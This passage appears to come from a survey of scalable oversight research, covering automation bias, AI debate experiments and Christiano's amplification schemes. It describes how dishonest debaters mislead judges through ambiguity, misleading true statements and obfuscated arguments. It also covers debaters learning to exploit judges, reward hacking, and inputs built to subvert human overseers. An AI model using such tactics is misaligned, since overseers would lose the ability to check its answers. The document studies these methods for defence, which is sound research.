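Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. A judge who accepts "yes, the conclusion follows" because the system is usually right shows automation bias. If the judge then takes the yearly corrosion rates as further support and skims past the graph, the judge also shows confirmation bias. In the main experiment the belief came from a machine, so both biases could have contributed.

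*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A judge in recursive reward modelling could make either error. An assistant may tell the judge that a sound step is faulty, or it may leave an item, such as exposure times, off its list, and the judge may then never look for it.

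A heavy mental load appears to make automation bias worse. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed earlier studies and found that the bias was associated with how demanding a decision was. They found it in people doing a single task as well as in those juggling several, such as pilots, for whom many researchers had thought it was a problem. The single tasks typically involved making a diagnosis when the machine's advice was hard to verify. Judging a long technical argument is also a single task in which claims are hard to verify.

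However, the evidence is uneven, and few of the reviewed studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which people followed wrong alerts from prescribing software and missed errors it had not flagged. Harder tasks and interruptions did not make either mistake more common, and correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

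Judges who defer because they are overloaded may not notice that they are doing so, because deferring feels easier. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less taxing, even in cases where they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A developer who asks judges how sure they are would therefore be misled.

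### When the adviser knows more than the judge

The largest reviews of people working with AI suggest that the result in *Confirmation bias* is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

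The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One experiment in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both patterns with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. People made the final decisions, so the combination did worse than the AI on hotel reviews because they overturned more of its right decisions than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

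A larger update suggests that newer AI systems are no easier to work with, although Recchia and colleagues point out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no clear loss or gain. For the update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The AI agents may also have made mistakes that the small human audits missed. But the estimate is close to the earlier one and comes from an almost entirely different set of studies.

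These reviews measure overall performance, so they are indirect evidence about supervision. A judge who lowers the combined score may still catch some mistakes that the AI would have missed on its own. Developers can use such a judge in training if they know how many right answers the judge rejects.

People may also do badly in these experiments because they get no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten had told participants whether their decisions were right. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included a small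 loss. The studies compared also differed in other ways, and none varied feedback directly. Bowman and colleagues gave feedback after every question, and accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

If feedback does help, that is another reason to let judges practise on questions with known answers. A judge who never learns which answers were right cannot tell which explanations tend to accompany wrong ones, so an explanation only gives that judge more persuasive text.

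### Committing to a view first

Judges who form their own view before they see the model's should be harder to sway. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people and AI worked together less well when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' own study noticed something similar, and one reported that asking for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question had "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

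Recording a first impression is not enough. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments did so, and most still followed the model. The questions were so hard that their first impressions were close to chance, which left them little to commit to. It would be better for judges to do their research and record a verdict before they see the answer. Nobody has tested this directly, but the results of the ten people who used only web search give some idea of what it could achieve.

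Suppose a judge who answers before seeing the model's answer is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On two-option questions they will agree about 62% of the time, and the answers they agree on will be right 89% of the time. The judge will reject 27% of the model's right answers, but will also accept only 27% of its wrong ones, whereas a judge who always defers will accept them all. The real benefit would be smaller because some questions mislead both people and models. Even so, two judges with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how useful they are for training, depending on whether they saw the model's answer first.

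Prior commitment is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that makes people stop and think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found no significant difference in mental load between the versions it compared, so developers can choose among them mainly by how well they work.

### Hiding which side the model favours

Where judges cannot do their own research first, developers can show them the case for each answer without revealing which one the model prefers. The preliminary experiment came close to this, but its participants could ask for the model's opinion at any time, including by clicking a button on the page. Its encouraging result on the model's wrong answers is therefore a reason to test proper blinding, but it cannot show how well that would work.

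Hiding the model's preference from judges deprives them of useful information. If a model is right 75% of the time, its preference is a better guide than a lay judge's hunch, and judges who can't see it may well be less accurate overall. That would make blinding a poor choice for someone who only wants the best available answer. In training, however, the developers already have the model's preference and need the judge to add information to it.

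Judges may also guess what has been hidden. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. Even with a label removed from the page, the judge still knows what the model will claim and that it is usually right about other things, and may still work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

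### More time and outside sources

Time pressure encourages people to rely on whatever help they have. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies that support this, so a very short limit is likely to increase deference, but the effect of a longer limit is less certain. In the second wave of the main experiment, participants could spend more than 20 minutes on a question and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Few took the extra time, and accuracy in this wave stayed at around 75%. These participants too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research. The second wave also had different instructions and only 39 people, so it is a weak test of the effect of time alone. But more time will not help judges who don't know what would count as a contradiction.

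Outside sources help most when they can settle a question quickly. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work finding that people rely on AI less when checking its suggestion takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. One of the Lojban questions depended on whether a word meant weeping or screaming, which a dictionary can answer. A question about evidence law was harder to settle. One participant found several exceptions that seemed to make a statement admissible, saw no reason to choose the other option, and became more confident in a wrong answer.

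Developers can make checking easier by requiring the model to give an exact quotation and page number for each claim about a document, and by using software to confirm that the quotation is genuine. The judge of the corrosion report could then turn straight to the table on page 31. This protects against invented evidence, but the model still selects what to quote. A judge could confirm every yearly corrosion rate it cites and still miss evidence it left out.

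## Does an opposing debater protect the judge?

In most experiments with human judges, an opposing debater does protect the judge, but the benefit varies a lot. Judges picked the right answer up to 88% of the time after a debate in which software checked the quotations, but only 58% of the time, not far above chance, when the debaters had no text to quote from. The usual comparison also makes debate look better than it is, because the alternative is an adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time. And a dishonest debater can win with a long argument that contains a flaw neither side can find.

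### How good does the judge have to be?

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and Askell expected debate to backfire if the judge's ability was below some threshold. Irving's 2019 slides, *Safety at OpenAI*, described this threshold in terms of moral judgment as well as reasoning ability. He thought debate could align systems much stronger than the judge if the judge was above the threshold.

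Irving suspected that people are close to the threshold. That would be an odd coincidence, but he offered a historical explanation. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world within 70,000 years. If this happened soon after humans passed a similar threshold in reasoning, they would still be near it.

He suggested measuring the safety margin by paying debaters more for a successful lie than for a successful honest argument, and raising the bonus until honesty loses. Some arithmetic shows what to expect. If the judge sides with the truth with probability h, an honest debater wins with probability h and a liar with probability 1 − h. When a successful lie pays k times as much, lying becomes the better strategy once

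k > h / (1 − h).

That happens once the reward for lying is just over five times as large if the judge is right 84% of the time, or 1.4 times as large if the judge is right 58% of the time. The calculation treats the debaters' skills as fixed, but training would improve them.

### The first trials

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions such as how a melting iceberg behaves. Dishonest debaters evaded their opponents in several ways, such as avoiding precise answers, using ambiguous wording and reinterpreting it later, or making true statements that were misleading together. Barnes and Christiano wrote new rules against each of these tactics but found no remedy for long arguments with a hidden flaw.

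In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debate with human debaters, human judges and hard reading-comprehension questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither their one-turn nor their two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In a one-turn debate the debaters can't answer each other, so it tests little more than the effect of reading two opposing arguments.

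### Longer debates with human judges

Four later studies used longer exchanges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) already had strong views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered little-known technologies such as mirror-image molecules.

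All four compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The last column applies the formula above to the debate results.

| Study and debaters | Accuracy before or without help | After consultancy | After debate | Bonus at which lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 5.3 times |
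| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% | 3.5 times |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | 7.3 times |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% | 2.3 times |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% | 1.4 times |

In Michael and colleagues' study, 19 people, 12 of them from a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation verified by the software. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy was only just significant, but the debates were about a third shorter.

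An opposing debater helps the judge more when the dishonest side is persuasive. With GPT-4, the advantage of having an opponent disappeared, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants misled them 40% of the time.

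Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a model that could not see the story pick the most convincing one. In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, even though this is the kind of selection described in earlier sections as dangerous. Accuracy rose because the selection improved the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one. In consultancy, the same method made the judge less accurate.

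That result is encouraging, but it comes from a short search guided by a model's judgements. The human judges saw only strongly optimised debaters, so the experiment cannot show whether people's accuracy would also rise with persuasiveness. Michael and colleagues similarly caution that the debaters in their own study may have missed a dishonest strategy that reliably beats the judge.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream judges and five for the sceptics, though the five-point difference could be due to chance. The mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 9% in debate.

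Carro and colleagues used the most capable debaters but got the weakest result. Each debater got three turns of at most 100 words. There was no shared text to quote, and the judges were not allowed to look anything up. Of the 92 people who answered a question after judging a debate on it, 19 switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, a significant improvement. But with so few people, their final accuracy of 58% is not clearly better than guessing, or than the 49% that a separate group of 80 reached after consultancy. The consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57% to 73% with no gain in accuracy.

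After a debate, judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, about two-thirds remained, and 94% of those were right. With the same cut-off, 74% of verdicts were right in Carro and colleagues' pooled debates. Developers could therefore leave low-confidence verdicts out of training, but the most confident mistakes would remain. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

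### Debates with model judges

Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with language models, which let them test nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and coding. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It clearly beat a judge answering without help only where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and it had little or no advantage on the other tasks. On the reading tasks, a judge given the whole text did at least as well as one shown a debate about it. Part of the rise from 60% to 88% in Khan and colleagues' study may therefore come from showing people passages of a story they had never read.

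Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to model judges. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, seems to fall below Irving's threshold, since its accuracy dropped from 72% before reading the debates to 48% afterwards. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Ability does not explain everything, since Claude Sonnet 4 started level with GPT-5.2 but fell to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

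None of the debaters that faced human judges had trained on those judges' verdicts, so the accuracy figures show how debate works before any training that could teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2026 that did train debaters, but neither used human judges. In one, Wells and colleagues found that training against a weaker model judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In the other, a team led by Kenton found that debate training produced less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) than ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

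### Is it the opponent, or the lying adviser?

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. The adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which also keeps consultancy comparable to debate, where one side is always wrong. But a developer's actual alternative to debate is a model that chooses its own answer and is often right.

Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong advice, which lets us estimate how accurate judges would be with a better consultant. Judges ended with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it and about 37% of the time when the consultant argued against it. With debate, they were right 70% of the time. Consultancy would be more accurate overall than debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time.

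For training, though, the important number is how many wrong answers the judge approves. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. At the rates above, judges in a consultancy would approve 84% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, so 20% of the approved answers would be wrong. If debate judges are equally good whichever side the model takes, they would approve 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so 12% of the approved answers would be wrong. Debate would produce cleaner training data despite being slightly less accurate overall, at 70% against 72%. The real gap could be wider, because judges who knew the adviser was usually right would probably trust it more when it was wrong.

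Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the adviser convinced the judge just as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In debate, the judge did a little worse than in consultancy when the model had chosen correctly, and much better when it had not. Forcing advisers to defend wrong answers therefore cannot explain all of debate's advantage over consultancy, at least for model judges.

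*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also did not force debaters to lie, and tested whether a critic helps a weak model judge reward the right answers. Carro and colleagues report that the critic helped only when the debating models were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic who knows no more than the judge has little to add. Roger proposed an even harder comparison in 2024, as *Confirmation bias* notes, with an adviser that picks its own side and has been trained to be convincing.

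It is also possible that judges benefit from seeing a case for each answer, and that the debaters' replies to each other add little. *Confirmation bias* describes a test by Arnesen and colleagues (2024) of "double consultancy", in which the judge gets an argument for each side without a debate between them, and which was the strongest of the alternatives they tried. None of the four studies in the table included it, so they cannot show how much the replies help human judges.

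Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser. An opposing debater has a reason to produce that evidence unasked, but in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had left out something important. In 38% of them, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it.

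### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the cases so far, the honest debater could in principle find the mistake and point to it. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", in which this is impossible. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so some step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

A quick test can prove that a number several hundred digits long is not prime, even when nobody knows how to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. At least one of those two claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the range they chose in two, and the honest debater faces the same problem again.

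Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this example, because finding factors is obviously hard. But as far as they could tell, someone could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

A judge learns little by checking one step of a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, like the tree in the previous section, and all of them must hold. The judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound and that it contains exactly one false step. If the judge checks a random step and finds it correct, the chance that the whole argument is sound should rise from 50% to 50.02%. To become 95% confident, the judge would have to check about 970 steps and find no errors.

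Honest arguments can be just as delicate. Barnes and Christiano mapped less than half of one honest argument about physics and already had around 30 steps. Among the steps at the ends of its branches, the largest disagreement was over whether a step was almost 100% certain or 96% certain. If 30 independent steps were each 96% certain, the chance that all of them held would be only 29%. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect judges to judge each step that precisely.

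Irving illustrated the same difficulty with black swans. Alice says there are none, because Bob is clever and would have found one. Bob says he can't find one but that they may still exist. Whether his failure counts as evidence depends on how good he is at finding swans, and the judge may have no way to know that. In the corrosion debate, the critic won by finding a graph on page 19. If the critic had found nothing, the judge could not have told whether the report was sound or the critic had missed something.

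Random checks work much better when an argument can survive a few mistakes. If a conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a wrong step.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on that difference. In its protocol, one debater, the prover, makes a claim and defends it, while the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The estimator has to be suitably uncertain about where the flaw might be, but no longer has to find it.

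1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is always the reverse.
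5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat the process with it. After the last split, the human judge rules on one small claim, and the ruling takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

In the earlier argument with one false step among 1,024, the estimator knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0%. The prover splits the argument into four groups of 256 steps. The estimator replies that exactly one group contains a mistake and that all four are equally likely to be that group. Each group then has a 75% chance of being sound, but the chance that all four are sound is still 0%, so the estimator has not contradicted itself.

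The prover picks a group and splits it again, and the estimator gives each part a 94% chance of being correct. After five splits, the judge checks a single step, to which the estimator gave a 99.9% chance. The prover doesn't know whether this step is the false one, so on average it gains nothing by lying.

An honest prover can still win. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, the prover can follow that error down through the sub-claims until the estimator gives inconsistent probabilities or the judge's ruling exposes the error. Later rounds are worth more points, so the points the prover gains by being right at the end outweigh those it lost earlier.

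Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can hold off a dishonest prover, on average, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. The honest prover's guarantee needs more. There must be a way of splitting the claim such that the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly, and the argument must be stable. If each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion must be at most

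ρ · ε,

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If a claim needs nine sub-claims to be true, a mistake in any one of them is fatal and ρ is 9. Now suppose the claim is that most of nine studies support a drug, and six of them do. Two of those six would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is only 3. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ multiplied by itself once per level. With three levels, that is 27 debates for the stable argument and 729 for the fragile one.

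When a true claim has only fragile arguments to support it, the prover loses and the protocol rejects the claim. This is less dangerous than accepting a false claim, but it makes the protocol less useful. Mathematical proofs are typically fragile, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

The protocol also has practical limits. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split, which comes to 4,096 for four sub-claims and about 134 million for nine. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so it doesn't ensure a correct verdict in every debate. An earlier version of the mathematics defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. How to train language models with the protocol remains an open question.

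The proof also assumes that the judge's final ruling is correct. Splitting the argument may make that ruling easier, but it doesn't protect the judge if most people would get the last small claim wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies conversations between a person and one model. Its guarantees allow for people who carry out a check incorrectly, but somebody has to supply a limit on how often that happens. A later section discusses versions of debate that tolerate some errors by the judge.

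### Rules that help the judge

Machine-checked quotations have the clearest experimental support. Khan and colleagues removed them in a test with model judges, and accuracy fell because the dishonest debater could invent a different story. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, accuracy rose well above its normal level. Model judges sometimes believed quotations labelled as unverified, even after being told not to, so it would be safer to delete such quotations before the judge sees them. On subjects without a text to quote, debaters need another kind of evidence that the judge can trust, such as experimental data.

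Genuine quotations can still be selective. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than human debaters did, but the consultants' judges were less accurate.

A debate also needs enough turns for each side to answer. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the wrong verdicts in their human debates, the judge had stopped after the first round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. They suggest requiring another round in both situations. More rounds after that may not help. In Khan and colleagues' tests of this with model judges, the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, became less accurate after the second round, and GPT-4 Turbo did not improve.

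Both sides should have the same length limit, because Khan and colleagues found that longer arguments won more often with a model judge. Strict limits also removed AI's lead over human persuaders in the political experiments described earlier. Earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time.

Narrowing the debate to one disputed point makes it harder to dodge questions. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, the debaters state their claims and objections, one objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A dishonest debater might respond with claims that are each true but misleading together, so the rules also let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer. A small penalty for choosing the next point discourages debaters from returning to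 the same one forever.

Narrowing the debate saves the judge a great deal of reading, but it also means an obfuscated argument can succeed if the honest debater doesn't know which point to pursue. The human judges in the table all read or took part in the whole exchange, so their accuracy doesn't show how well people would judge narrowed debates.

Barnes and Christiano propose dealing with ambiguity through cross-examination, which involves saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later and quote its replies, and the copy has no record of the debate since then. In the corrosion debate, the defender might say that the report "corrects for" the different exposure times. The critic could ask the saved copy whether the correction assumes steady corrosion, then produce the graph if the answer is yes or quote the report's own method if it is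 no.

Questions from the judge seem to be a poor substitute for an opposing debater. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. A judge who has not read the story may not know what to ask, but an opposing debater has read it and can challenge the weak point in an argument.

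## Does showing each person only small pieces protect amplification?

Amplification gives each person only part of a problem. If the parts are small enough, perhaps nobody will see an input complex enough to mislead them. This is plausible in theory, but nobody has measured how much protection it gives. Smaller parts also require more people, which creates more chances to fail, and those people can't use knowledge that depends on seeing the whole task. In a 2026 experiment, splitting tasks helped people look things up but did not help them detect deception.

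### Why a larger team is more exposed

Suppose each consultation with a person has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong. If answering a question takes a million independent consultations, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 63%. The basic scheme aims to approximate an exponentially large team, so it could easily need that many.

One failure can also lead to others, because a misled person writes the sub-questions that other people answer. Suppose each misled person sends 16 messages. If each message has a 5% chance of misleading its reader, one misled person misleads 0.8 others on average, and the errors eventually die out. If the chance is 10%, the average is 1.6, and one misled person leads to about 110 newly misled people at the tenth step.

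These calculations assume that people fail independently. But in amplification, most of the team consists of copies of one model that learned from the same person, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead them all.

In 2016, Christiano divided the problem into two parts. Reliability amplification combines agents that occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. Security amplification combines agents that certain inputs can mislead into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them.

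### Outvoting random failures

To improve reliability, Christiano proposed giving each decision to three copies. They discuss it, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals they approve of. If each copy fails with probability ε, the chance that two or more fail is about 3ε². If ε is one in a million, that chance is about three in a trillion.

When there is a failure, usually only one of the three copies fails, which happens with probability about 3ε. If the group then picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, so its overall failure rate would be about ε, the same as a single copy's. To improve on that, the other two copies have to be better than chance at recognising a good proposal.

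Even if two sound copies always outvote a faulty one, voting has to reduce errors faster than the growing team adds them. Suppose each answer takes ten consultations, and three copies vote on every one. If a single copy fails 1% of the time, the whole process fails about 0.3% of the time. But if a single copy fails 10% of the time, the whole process fails about 25% of the time, and further rounds raise that rate.

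The copies must also be able to agree on an answer when a question has many acceptable ones, and no copy can be much more capable than the others. A very capable bad copy could sway the discussion or propose something whose faults the others cannot see.

Voting can work extremely well when errors are close to independent, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their language-model agents completed the 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Each agent made one move, knowing only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each step, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead.

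If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With an error rate of one in a thousand and k = 3, a step goes wrong about one time in a billion. The chance of getting every step right is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting, and the system made no errors.

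The task suited this method because the steps were similar and nobody was trying to mislead the agents. Even so, a few steps were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps where several agents made mistakes.

Voting backfires on any step that most agents get wrong, as it did when the corrosion report misled the eleven judges. One such step would usually ruin the whole run, so an attacker would need to find only one.

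### Making attacks harder to find

Christiano calls an input an attack if it makes a person stop cooperating honestly. His argument for security amplification needs a measure of how complex an attack is.

He imagines producing questions at random, by any method that is not deliberately harmful. Half the time, the method is to make up some other question first and then pick one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it. If this process produces the question Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is

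k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A 20-bit question comes up about once in a million tries. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k⁰ be the complexity below which people cannot usefully split questions any further.
2. Suppose k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, so that the simplest useful questions are all safe.
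3. When a group receives a question of complexity kᴬ or more, it keeps splitting the question until every piece is simpler than kᴬ.
4. No member of the group then sees an attack, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on one person.
5. Groups can take the place of individuals in a larger group, which raises the complexity again. After enough rounds, finding an attack becomes infeasible.

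The third step works only if sub-questions are simpler than the questions they come from. Here, a sub-question is simple if it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu.

To make this precise, suppose each question splits into N sub-questions, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to the sub-question Q′. The random process can reach Q′ through any of them, so

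µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The 2 comes from the process using this method half the time, and the N from it picking one of N sub-questions. Q′ must be simpler than the original question if the original question contributes less than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets. With 16 sub-questions the limit is 1/32, so each sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about where it came from.

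In the corrosion example, "Did the coated pipes have four months' less exposure than the uncoated ones?" reveals a lot about the original question, while "Is this number equal to that one?" could have come from almost any original question. Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one and hoped somebody would find a better one.

### How small would the pieces have to be?

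The argument also depends on the simplest useful questions being safe. Christiano considered a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about every kind of attack that anyone has thought of. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would not include an attack on such a person, and fairly unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). These figures are intuitions, and he did not know where between the two attacks would start to appear.

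William Saunders, who wrote an analysis of the scheme, worked out roughly how much material these numbers allow a person to see:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

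"The conversion assumes steady corrosion, but the graph on page 19 shows it speeding up" has 15 words, so it already exceeds the size Christiano felt safe with.

He thought people could test the lower figure by hand. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce about 2 million. He guessed that people trying to write attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random search would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, a range that includes 10⁸. Nobody could test the upper figure this way, since 10³⁰ questions would take about 30 trillion years at a billion per second.

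A search can miss attacks that exist. An attack that comes up on average once in 10⁸ random questions has a 37% chance of being missed in a search of 10⁸ questions. If a question misleads the testers too, they will record it as safe, so developers need planted items here as well.

### Working on a text that nobody reads

If each person can safely see only ten words, nobody can read a whole paragraph. Christiano's solution was meta-execution, in which people work on a text without reading it as a whole. They exchange messages, each containing a few words and some pointers to other messages or to copies of the person. A reader sees the words and a label for each pointer, but not what it points to. They can open a pointer, create a new copy, send a copy a message and see its reply, or finish by replying themselves. Messages never change, and each copy can perform only a limited number of operations.

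For the corrosion report, the first person might see only "Does [claim] follow from [data]?" Without opening either pointer, they could ask a copy what [claim] compares and get the reply "[group 1] with [group 2]". They could then ask another copy whether the two groups received the same treatment. That copy would ask for a list of conditions and send each pair of values to another copy to compare. One of these copies would compare 8 with 12 and reply that they differ, without knowing that the numbers are months or that the report is about pipes.

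The people who wrote the report would then have limited influence over what each person sees. Most messages would come from other copies, which are trying not to mislead anyone.

Christiano considered how this would work against three imagined attacks. One is a trigger phrase that makes a person fail as soon as they read it. Under meta-execution, nobody reads the attacker's sentence, because each copy sees only a single word or a statement such as "[x] has property [y]". The attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random. But if the phrase is common, it will come up anyway.

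An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to deal with, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. Christiano uses the term for an argument that persuades people who would not think it should have if they fully understood how it did so. He proposes reviewing an outline of the evaluation, such as "I concluded [x] from [a] and [b]", without the persuasive details. If one step was at fault, the group can split it into smaller ones.

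However, an argument might also look convincing in outline, and so might an outline of the review, and so on indefinitely. Splitting the work further would never expose such an argument. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example of one that was wrong. The obfuscated arguments he and Barnes later studied may come close.

The third attack exploits a broken intuition, which is a wrong answer that people reach within seconds and cannot explain. The group cannot split the intuition into smaller pieces, but it can ask the question again with the details changed, look for reasons to distrust the reaction, and treat the reaction as only one piece of evidence. These checks help if the fault depends on the details, but changing the details will not reveal a mistake that people make on every version of the question.

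### What people lose when they see only pieces

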